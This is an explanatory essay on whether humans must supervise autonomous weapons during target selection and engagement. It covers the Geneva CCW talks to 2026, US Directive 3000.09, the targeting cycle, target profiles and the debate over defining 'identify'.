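# Human supervision of autonomous weapons during target selection and engagement

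## The question and the background it needs

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human doing so. Countries already develop and use such weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, in The Express Tribune, 2026), and governments have been discussing them in Geneva under a UN arms treaty since 2013. Much of that discussion is about whether a person must supervise the weapon while it selects and strikes targets, or whether limits and judgements made before launch can be enough.

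Suppose an officer learns that enemy soldiers are travelling to the front in hired buses. She launches an armed drone that can circle for hours, gives it a search area and a target profile (the set of features, detectable by sensors, that the weapon uses to identify a target), and turns to other work. An hour later, the drone detects a bus that fits the profile and dives into it. No one on her side has seen that bus, which raises the question of who judged the strike, and when.

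The officer made her judgement an hour before the strike, and it covered any bus in the area that would fit the profile. Engineers had made another, perhaps years before, when they set how close a match the software needs. At the moment of the strike, the software only matched sensor data to a profile, and it is debatable whether that counts as a judgement. The facts on the road may also have changed since the officer decided. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the laws of war, raises nearly this case in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which a civilian bus carries soldiers for a time, then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon hits it. The ICRC sees a significantly lower risk of this with tanks or warships, which are military by their nature. A person watching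 the drone's video might have noticed that the passengers were now civilians, but she might have had only four seconds and a blurred picture to judge from.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition uses three verbs. To identify is to recognise that an object or person matches a target description. To select is to decide on a particular object or person to attack. To engage is to apply force to that target, from the commitment to strike until the effect. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting, already calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions", whose automation makes a weapon count as autonomous.

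The definition that governments adopted in Geneva in September 2026 has the same core. It covers any combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating the system (quoted in Aurel Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The November 2024 draft, which the US Congressional Research Service (2025) reproduced, was looser and required only that a weapon could identify "and/or" select a target and then engage it.

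Of the three verbs, "select" does the most to distinguish autonomous weapons from related systems. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats selection as the core of the definition because it separates an autonomous weapon from software that only advises a human who picks targets, and from a missile that strikes a target a human has already picked.

The officer's drone is close to that second boundary because she described what she wanted hit, but a description is not enough to take the weapon out of the category. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert group that handles the subject in Geneva, a weapon stayed within the definition even where a human operator had set the parameters of the target. The group's chair made a finer distinction at the last session in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, which is automatic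 and not an official record, he distinguished a specific group of targets determined by the attacking personnel, such as one particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system works out which objects to strike. A weapon that chooses within a class is autonomous, and the drone does this because the officer named a kind of bus and left the drone to find one.

The chair also stated for the record that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, so a system is classified by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a weapon that can find, choose and strike targets on its own is autonomous whether or not a person is watching, and the definition therefore leaves the question of supervision open.

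Sari points out that "the weapon" could be a network of sensors, software and launchers rather than a single object with a single operator, and that the combination might change from one strike to the next.

UN documents use the term *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, at the group's September 2025 session China, Russia, the United States and several others wanted to keep the word "lethal" because it is in the group's mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Switzerland and many more thought it unnecessary, partly because the laws of war do not classify weapons by lethality. The word matters less than one might expect, since under the December 2025 draft a weapon could still meet the definition even if someone could use it to damage objects or to injure without killing.

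### Approval, veto, or launch alone

A person can stand in three quite different relations to a weapon that is able to find its own targets.

Under approval, the system finds a candidate target and does not strike until a person says yes. Under a veto, the system shows what it is about to strike and goes ahead unless a person stops it. Under launch alone, a person sets limits, which may cover the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, then releases the weapon and takes no further part. Soldiers and lawyers often call these arrangements human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

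Approval and veto can look the same, with one operator at one screen, but they differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If she hesitates, is busy with another alarm, or loses the radio link, a weapon that needs her approval does not strike, while one that she can only veto does. Real-time supervision here means that a person watches the weapon while it operates and can step in before it applies force. A veto is its simplest form.

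An officer who only launches the weapon may still have exercised judgement by thinking hard about the area, the hour and the target profile. But she did all of this before launch, based on conditions that she expected and could not check again.

The same weapon may offer all three arrangements as settings, so a crew could require approval near a town and switch to launch alone on the open sea. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, applies to both autonomous and "semi-autonomous" weapons (text annotated by Scharre, 2023). It uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected.

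### Three rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, has three rules on attacks that come up in every part of this debate.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm. They also require an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

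The main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which binds only the states that have joined it. Türkiye has not joined, as its delegate reminded the group in September 2026. States outside the protocol are still bound by customary law, but they do not always agree on what it contains.

Governments have long agreed that IHL covers autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group's first report, in 2017, affirmed that IHL applies fully to all weapon systems. The December 2025 draft adds that IHL places obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Lawyers disagree about what those obligations require of a person during the attack itself.

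### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons "which may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects", in the words of its full title. Its separate protocols each cover a kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers, or a related problem. The treaty has 128 states parties, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). These states, called the "High Contracting Parties", usually meet once a year. About every five years they hold a larger Review Conference, which can consider proposals for new protocols.

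The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work on autonomous weapons. Every member state may send a delegation, and non-member states, international organisations and campaign groups can also attend. The group cannot make law. It reports to the member states, which decide what to do with the report.

Both levels work by consensus. The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) repeats the explicit instruction that the group must "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". One determined objector can therefore be enough to stop a proposal. In December 2021, for example, The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any advance towards legally binding measures. A phrase survives if no delegation refuses it, even if delegations interpret it differently. Just before the final text came up for adoption,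 Türkiye had its own reading of several paragraphs entered in the record.

The first mandate dates from 2013, when the member states asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on the questions these technologies raise. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference set up the GGE in 2016 to build on those meetings, and the group first met in November 2017. In 2019 the member states endorsed guiding principles that the group had drawn up, and asked it to spend 2020 and 2021 exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations. The Sixth Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). It extended the work into 2022.

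The mandate that led to the 2026 text came from the annual meeting of 15 to 17 November 2023. The group had to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument". Delegations would write down what rules might contain and leave for later whether the result would be a treaty. The group was to report to the Seventh Review Conference, preferably finishing its work before the end of 2025. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, steered the talks with a "rolling text", a draft he revised between sessions. When he presented the outcome, he counted 30 days of formal meetings over the three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

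The last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The report is dated Friday 4 September, but AFP reported that the group reached agreement on Saturday. On Friday the chair had proposed to "stop the clock" and reconvene at 7:30 p.m., which may explain the difference. The group asked the Seventh Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide, again by consensus, how the work should continue. The conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 but ran into Saturday 21 November. It gave the group two more years to elaborate an instrument, whose legal form is still undecided.

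### Why "in the loop" is too coarse

An attack with an autonomous weapon is a sequence of jobs, and a machine may do some of them and a person others. Public debate often reduces this to whether there is a human in the loop. According to CNAS (2021), a think tank in Washington, the US military gradually automated many of these jobs: acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot, and guiding the munition in its last stretch of flight. Eventually it fielded systems that operated autonomously across the whole sequence.

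People with different kinds of control over an attack could each claim, with some justification, to be in the loop. A gunner who locks a missile onto a tank chooses the target and leaves the steering to the missile. An air-defence operator may keep the decision to fire but choose from a list of objects that software alone found, classified and ranked. The officer with the drone wrote the description but did not choose the bus or the moment.

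The phrase also doesn't specify when the person acts or how much she knows. Someone who approves a strike after looking at an icon on a map for two seconds is in the loop. Someone who launches a weapon that hunts only warships is out of the loop, even if she has studied that stretch of sea for a week and has good reason to think that only warships enter it. Her judgement may well be better informed than the first person's, until a hospital ship changes course towards the area. Comparing the two cases requires knowing which function each person performed, what she could see at the time, and whether she could still change the result afterwards.

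## How the targeting cycle is divided into functions

Armed forces divided attacks into steps to organise their staffs and strike faster, long before anyone thought of handing some of those steps to software. Lawyers and diplomats later drew up much shorter lists to decide what kinds of weapon need special rules. The military and legal lists use some of the same words in different ways, which accounts for a fair amount of the confusion about supervision.

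### The six-phase cycle

US and NATO doctrine both divide targeting into six phases, with slightly different names. Suppose a commander wants to slow the arrival of enemy reinforcements at a front.

In phase one, the commander turns the aims of the campaign into written objectives and guidance for the staff, including restrictions, for example that the railway has to be usable after the war. Phase two is target development. Analysts study how the enemy moves troops and nominate targets whose loss would slow that movement, such as a fuel depot or a bridge. Other staff check the intelligence behind each nomination and whether the law and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use force) allow an attack. This produces a list of targets in order of priority. The staff keep a separate list of places that no one may strike.

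In phase three, capabilities analysis, staff match each target on the list to weapons that could have the desired effect. They estimate the likely harm to civilians and may change the weapon, angle of attack or time to reduce it. In phase four, the commander approves targets and assigns them to units. In phase five, mission planning and force execution, each unit plans its own attack, checks that the facts still hold, and carries it out. In phase six, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again, and their findings are used in the next cycle.

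The commander formally decides to attack in phase four, but people make important decisions in every phase. An analyst who nominates a bridge but not a depot shapes the attack before the commander sees the target list, and the aircrew in phase five can usually still turn back.

These phases come from the established doctrine, which the US has since revised. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reported that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026. According to internal documents that Bloomberg had seen, the new version allows for greater use of AI in designating targets.

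### The sequence for fleeting targets

Some targets are exposed too briefly for the full cycle. A mobile rocket launcher may fire from a forest road and drive off within minutes, and no planner could have listed it at that location in advance. Doctrine has a quicker sequence for such cases within phase five: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Soldiers often call it the "kill chain".

In the *find* step, sensors sweep an area, following guidance on what to look for and where, and detect a possible target, which may be no more than a warm object under some trees. To *fix* it, operators use more sensors to identify the object and its exact location, and they estimate how long it will stay there. The *track* step keeps that location up to date. *Target*, used here as a verb, usually involves the most work. Staff choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm, check the no-strike list and the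 rules of engagement, clear the airspace, and present the case to someone with the authority to approve a strike. This step results in an order, and in the *engage* step a crew receives it and fires. The *assess* step uses whatever the sensors can see afterwards to produce a recommendation on whether to fire again.

A person normally confirms what the object is during the fix step and authorises the strike during the target step. The crew may have a last chance to call off the strike during the engage step.

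With the officer's drone, which searched an area for buses carrying soldiers, this sequence happens in a different order, because people deliberate before the drone finds anything. The officer did as much of the target step as she could before launch by choosing the weapon, considering which civilians might be on those roads, and checking her orders. After launch, the drone finds, fixes, tracks and engages. The usual legal term for what the drone does when a bus appears is "selection", which covers much less than what a staff does when it "targets" something.

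### The ICRC's "critical functions"

The military sequence doesn't help much in deciding which weapons need special rules, because many ordinary weapons automate some part of it. For example, homing missiles track targets, and almost any drone can navigate. The ICRC therefore looked for the parts whose automation made a legal difference. For an expert meeting in March 2014, it defined autonomous weapons by their "critical functions", which it listed as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. By 2016 it had reduced the main list to selecting and attacking. The Pentagon had already used a similar pair in 2012, when it defined autonomous weapons as ones that can "select and engage" targets.

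The ICRC stopped at two functions because the rules on attacks are about who or what gets hit, and with how much force. An autopilot that plots a route around a hill determines neither, nor does a camera that feeds a screen or a seeker that stays pointed at a tank a gunner has picked. The two-function test also does not depend on how advanced a weapon is. A munition with fairly crude electronics can be autonomous, while a drone that relies heavily on machine learning may not be if a person picks each target.

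The ICRC's 2016 definition partly covers sensing and tracking. Under it, "select" includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, but only when a machine does these things in the course of choosing a target itself. The ICRC took a similar position at an online consultation in May 2025. According to *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025), the ICRC told delegations that identification and selection usually happen in a single process and that one concept should cover both, though other delegations wanted "identify" listed separately.

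The omission of tracking is the most doubtful. If a seeker loses a tank behind a barn and starts tracking a tractor that comes out the other side, the target has changed, but few people would say that the seeker "selected" the tractor.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has a more detailed scheme, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is internal policy and binds only the department, but its definitions have spread well beyond it. They figured in a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over using its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

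Under the directive, a weapon is an *autonomous weapon system* if an operator only has to activate it and it can then select and engage targets with no more human input. The category also covers an *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system*, which is designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement, including when the weapon malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A supervised weapon can therefore still count as autonomous, as it can under the Geneva definition.

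*Semi-autonomous* weapons are meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may do most other jobs, from finding potential targets to guiding the weapon in, but the operator must decide what to engage.

*Target selection* is "the identification of an individual target" or of a specific group of targets "for engagement". A *specific target group* is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of target, such as a model of tank. The chair in Geneva made nearly the same distinction in 2026.

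The group rule leaves more of the target selection to software than the word "semi-autonomous" suggests. If an operator selects a formation of ten tanks, the weapon may select which of the ten to hit. Just Security describes a similar arrangement in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones carried software that could identify and prioritise targets within those groups, even after losing the radio link.

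The semi-autonomous category also includes some missiles that find their target only after launch. For example, an operator selects a ship and fires towards it, and near the end of the flight the missile's seeker switches on and homes in on what it detects. The Department of Defense classes such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew follow procedures that maximise the likelihood that only the selected ship is in the seeker's view when it switches on. A missile that cannot tell the selected ship from its neighbour can therefore still be semi-autonomous because of judgements people made before firing.

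The directive's exclusions include mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive's central standard, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

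The standard does not specify when a person must exercise this judgement. Before development, senior officials must verify that a weapon allows for it "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", and planning comes before launch. It seems that a commander who studies an area carefully and then releases an unsupervised weapon could meet the standard. The 2023 text does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the earlier edition did not contain it either and did not ban autonomous weapons.

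Other passages of the directive require testing to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the period and area its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and feedback on what the system is doing. The Department of Defense's ethical principles, which the directive repeats, also call for an ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. This is the closest the department comes to requiring a way to intervene during an attack, but it does not specify that a person must be watching.

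### Senior review, and who is exempt

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Among other things, they check the test plans or results, how the design limits failures, and whether lawyers have completed a legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

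Two exemptions from the senior review require operator supervision. The first covers weapons that select and engage only materiel, meaning equipment as opposed to people, to defend an installation or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers. The second covers weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and so are autonomous weapons, supervised or not, that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. All of these still go through the ordinary approval process.

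US policy thus treats supervision as one safeguard among several. A weapon can be approved without a supervisor, and having one does not exempt a weapon meant to attack people from the full review. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That may describe current practice, but the directive provides a way for such weapons to be approved.

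Outsiders have seen so little of the review that it is hard to tell how demanding it is. In March 2019, more than six years after the first edition of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). By late 2023 the department was declining to discuss the matter.

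### Revision in 2023 and the 2026 order to update

The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, had told Breaking Defense that the "fundamental approach" remained sound. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, said the new edition did not radically change the policy and called it inadequate partly for that reason.

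The 2023 edition was still in force in mid-2026. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the definitions here are from the 2023 edition.

The memorandum gives some idea of the update's direction. It calls for faster adoption of AI and criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. It also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". An update using that definition could still allow unsupervised attacks, since a commander can take corrective action between strikes. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary to ask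 how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

### Four weapons compared

The table applies these functions to four kinds of weapon. The second is modelled on earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives onto its target). According to Just Security, operators largely piloted it, but it could pursue a selected target on its own if the link failed. The third is modelled on the Israeli Harpy, which has searched for and attacked enemy radars since the early 1990s. The fourth is a radar-guided gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, that shoots down missiles just before they reach the ship.

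| Weapon | Who detects? | Who identifies? | Who selects? | Who engages? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The crew, using the drone's sensors | The crew | The crew | The crew fires; the missile may steer itself | The crew until release, and sometimes afterwards by steering the missile away |
| Drone with an operator-marked target | The operator, using the drone's camera | The operator | The operator | The operator commits; the drone flies the last stretch | The operator, while the radio link lasts |
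| Area-searching anti-radar munition | The munition | The munition, by comparing signals with a stored list of radar types | The munition | The munition | No one after launch, unless it has a data link |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | The gun's radar | The gun's computer, mainly from speed and course | The computer | The gun | The operator, if there is time |

Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that attacks a target marked by an operator is semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target. The anti-radar munition and the gun are both autonomous, and their rows are nearly the same for the first four functions, but they differ in who can stop them. If the United States were developing both weapons today, the munition would need the senior review, while the gun would be exempt if an operator supervised it and it defended a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

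Someone may or may not have the power to stop the weapon during the targeting cycle, but none of the military sequences includes stopping as a step. A list of functions can therefore cover everything the gun does without mentioning the sailor who is supposed to be watching it.

The table also leaves out some human choices. Someone programmed the list of radar types into the munition and chose where to send it, and someone switched the gun to automatic, presumably after deciding that no friendly aircraft would come in low and fast.

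### Testing the division

One large advantage of dividing an attack into functions is that a rule can assign a duty to someone. "A person selects each target" and "a person can end the attack until impact" are much more definite than "keep a human in the loop", and an inspector could check a weapon against either. Varella reports that at the May 2025 consultation, South Africa separated responsibility for engaging a target from responsibility for authorising the weapon's use, and wanted both made explicit so that there would be accountability for each.

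The functions are harder to separate inside the software. A typical image-recognition program takes in a video frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, so it detects and identifies objects in one step. Selection may then be a single line of code that picks the highest-scoring box above a threshold. If the law reserved selection for a person, an engineer could argue that the officer who set the threshold had made the selection. The Department of Defense also combines the terms, defining target selection as a form of "identification". A rule that assigns selection to a person would have to specify that the person decides on a particular object after the system has found it.

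The functions may also be split among different machines. For example, a drone spots a vehicle, a server elsewhere classifies it and assigns it to a launcher, and the launcher fires. Whether this is an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as part of the "weapon system", which is the problem Sari raised about the Geneva definition. This matters under Directive 3000.09 because the directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. If the Pentagon treated the drone and the server as separate systems, the machines that find and choose the target could both be exempt from the senior review. Just Security expects more autonomy to be spread across such networks and argues that this will put pressure on any policy built around the individual weapon.

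Weapons are also hard to classify when they can perform a function that their users keep for themselves. The Altius drone, made by the US arms company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The Pentagon could class the drone as semi-autonomous, because that category depends on how a weapon is meant to function. On the Geneva chair's reading, the drone would be autonomous because of what it is able to do. Outsiders often can't tell which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 UN report described the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, being used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

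Even a clear human selection can become outdated before the weapons arrive. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator selected a specific formation, but it no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. If they may, they are doing something very close to searching an area for a type of target, which would count as autonomous under the directive.

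The most serious weakness of a list that starts at detection is that it leaves out everything that happened earlier. In the table, the remotely piloted drone has the most human involvement of the four weapons. But its crew may have received the target from software that sifted the intelligence, nominated the building and ranked it above others, all of which belongs to phase two of the six-phase cycle. Just Security cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on parts of the process before anyone aims a weapon. It also cites Scale AI, which has described AI agents that would propose courses of action to commanders. A crew that receives a target from such software still identifies, selects and engages it under every definition above. How much the crew judges for itself depends on whether it can see the reasons for the nomination and has time to question them.

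## Identification and selection: when the machine chooses the target

A weapon that searches for its own targets relies only on its sensors and a description that people gave it before launch, whereas a crew that receives a target from software can at least look at the building before firing. The steps from description to strike are fairly easy to explain, but delegations in Geneva spent much of 2025 arguing about what to call them because the wording affects which weapons the rules will cover.

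### From a description to a target

A target profile is the description an autonomous weapon uses to identify targets. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon's sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. A profile of a military vehicle might combine its shape, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. A profile does not require AI, and a stored list of radar signals can be enough. With machine learning, engineers train a program on labelled images instead of listing features. The profile is then whatever the program has learned to recognise, which is harder for a commander to inspect.

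People write the target profile, or at least choose the training examples. Before launch, they usually also decide which kind of object to attack, whether the law allows it, how closely an object must match the profile, and where and for how long the weapon may search. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) explains that in a NATO operation, the alliance's governing council first approves the sets of targets that staff may consider. An autonomous weapon takes over only near the end of the targeting cycle. Sari expects this to continue for the foreseeable future, because a weapon carries much less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters has, and because software is poor at judging whether a source is reliable.

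After launch, the weapon first detects an object by separating it from the background. It then compares the sensor readings with the profile and calculates how well they fit. If the fit is good enough, it registers a match. If there are several matches, it has to pick one, perhaps the nearest, the closest fit, or the highest on a list of priorities.

The last two steps almost merge in the Harpy, an anti-radar munition, because it commits to attacking any signal that matches its stored list. Sari points out that in this kind of weapon a match also replaces validation and approval, which are separate human decisions in a headquarters.

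A match shows only that an object resembles the profile. Suppose software recognises 95% of rocket launchers and mistakes 1% of lorries for launchers. In an area with two launchers and 400 lorries, it would produce about two correct matches and four false ones. In a desert with two launchers and ten lorries, about 95% of its matches would be correct. The software is the same in both places, so the officer who chooses the search area can affect the accuracy of the attack as much as the engineers do. Requiring a closer match would reduce the number of false matches, but the weapon would probably also miss more launchers.

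Profiles also suit some targets better than others. A military radar's signal is closely tied to what makes it a military target, but a bus is a target only while the enemy is using it, which a profile of its shape can't show. The ICRC considers generalised profiles poorly suited to objects that become targets through their use, and it objects more strongly to profiles of people. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, but a sensor may hardly distinguish them from lawful targets. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, and on those triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The draft that the expert group was considering at the time had no such ban.

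A weapon that can recognise targets isn't necessarily autonomous. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to the expert group, describes a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The US military classes it as semi-autonomous if an operator picks a particular tank, but it could count as autonomous if the operator fires it to loiter over an area and find a tank.

### Whether the definition needs "identify"

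Any rule on supervision that governments agree in Geneva will apply only to weapons that meet their definition. The definition lists functions that a machine performs without human intervention. If "and" joins these functions, a weapon must perform all of them to qualify, so adding a function can only narrow the category or leave it unchanged.

The drafters added and removed the word "identify" several times. Sari writes that in 2019 the group agreed that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of these weapons. The July 2024 draft mentioned only selecting and engaging. Article 36 (2024), a British group that campaigns on weapons, welcomed that wording. The chair added "identify" in August and changed the wording to "identify and/or select, and engage" in November. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling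 text’* also accepted that version as a broad description of the weapons that needed rules.

In March 2025 Israel asked that the definition require all three functions, identification, selection and engagement. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), Israel's delegate argued that a definition requiring only identification and engagement could cover ordinary homing missiles. A person launches such a missile towards a specific target, and the missile finds the target on the way by identifying a certain signal. These missiles have existed for decades, and in Israel's view they raise no real issue of autonomy. Israel also wanted the definition to require that a weapon identify and select targets "independently".

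The ICRC spoke soon afterwards against making "identify" compulsory, and asked the other side what it meant by the word. The ICRC took "identify" to mean determining a general target profile, or a list of potential targets, to put into the system, and "select" to mean matching a specific person or object against that profile or list. People normally do the identifying in this sense, so making the word compulsory would exclude the weapons the ICRC was worried about. Sierra Leone also warned against excluding systems in which people only identify targets while the machine selects and engages them.

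Israel used the word for something a missile does in flight, while the ICRC used it for something people do before launch. Both positions were reasonable given those meanings.

### The chair's background paper

On 12 May 2025 the chair deleted "identify" again. According to Sari, the chair reasoned that a weapon typically has to identify a target before it can select it, so "select" already included identification. He also submitted a background paper, CCW/GGE.1/2025/CRP.1, on human judgement and control and on the critical functions, which delegations discussed online on 28 May.

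Varella, who reported on the consultation for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, writes that the paper described the critical functions with examples, including five loitering munitions. Article 36 complained that several of the tasks the paper described were mechanically the same. The United States and Article 36 objected to passages in which the weapon itself seemed to apply the rules of distinction or proportionality, since those are duties of the people who use it.

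The United States, Israel, South Korea and Singapore wanted to restore the word "identify". The US argued that a weapon that can't identify a target can't select it or direct force against it, and said that loitering munitions and ships' close-in guns generally can. It said automatic contact mines have historically lacked this ability and explode on contact. The US preferred to exclude rudimentary mines because they have existed for more than a century, were not the focus of the group's work, and already have their own rules. South Korea made similar remarks.

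The US also pointed out that the group had agreed in 2019 that identification was an essential characteristic. That agreement supports mentioning identification, but not requiring a weapon to perform all three functions. As Sari notes, the 2019 text joins the functions with "or", although delegations at the March session had cited it as a precedent for "and".

Austria led the opposition to adding "identify" to the definition, saying that only one of the paper's five loitering munitions would then count as an autonomous weapon. It wanted a broad definition and stressed that this would not ban everything the definition covered. Ireland also preferred to start with a broad definition and let states negotiate exclusions later. Brazil, Article 36 and the ICRC supported a broad scope too. Article 36 feared that a narrow definition might cover only extremely complex, futuristic systems. The ICRC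 was concerned that it could exclude the most basic weapons that react to their surroundings, which it thought were probably the most indiscriminate.

Austria rightly points out that a definition is not a ban, but this doesn't fully answer the other side. According to Sari, the chair's summary of the March session recorded a worry about both regulating and prohibiting weapons that forces already use lawfully. For example, a navy might reasonably object to new paperwork for a missile it has fired for 30 years.

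Austria's count is harder to assess. The US said that loitering munitions generally can identify targets, while Austria said that four of the paper's five could not. Both are unlikely to be right unless they meant different things by "identify". A munition that finds its own target must recognise it somehow, so Austria's figure makes most sense if "identify" means something more demanding, such as writing the profile.

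Whether mines count as autonomous weapons is a disagreement about scope that clearer vocabulary would not settle. The ICRC counts them as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons because their surroundings set them off once someone has laid them. Sari thinks they typically only react and do not choose between targets. The word "identify" does not clearly include or exclude mines, because a mine that explodes only under the weight of a vehicle is arguably using a target profile with one feature. If governments want to leave mines to the existing rules, explicitly excluding them would be clearer than relying on everyone to interpret "identify" the same way.

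### Why one meaning would empty the definition

*Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security and the University of Utrecht raised the confusion over "identification" at the September 2025 session. They explained that some delegations seemed to use the word to mean developing target profiles, and others to mean recognising objects or people that match a profile. They warned that the draft would apply to far fewer weapons if states adopted the first meaning. The ICRC agreed, because many autonomous weapons cannot set their own profiles.

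According to Sari, a widespread working assumption is that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets. If a weapon had to write its own target profile to count as autonomous, the Harpy would fall outside the definition, because people supply its library of radar signals. So would the officer's drone that searched for buses. The definition would cover only machines that determined what kinds of thing to attack, and governments could agree to strict rules on supervising such machines without changing how they use any of their current weapons.

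Sari finds five meanings of "identify" in the group's discussions. For each meaning, the table shows who or what does the identifying when a force uses an anti-radar munition like the Harpy, and what would happen if the definition required the machine to do it.

| Meaning of "identify" | Who does it? | Effect of requiring the machine to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that an object is there | The munition | Excludes very little |
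| Write the target profile | People, before launch | Excludes nearly all existing weapons |
| Match an object to the profile | The munition | Excludes weapons that react without comparing, arguably including contact mines |
| Confirm that an object is the one target a person picked earlier | No one, since no person picked a particular radar | Excludes weapons that search for a type of target |
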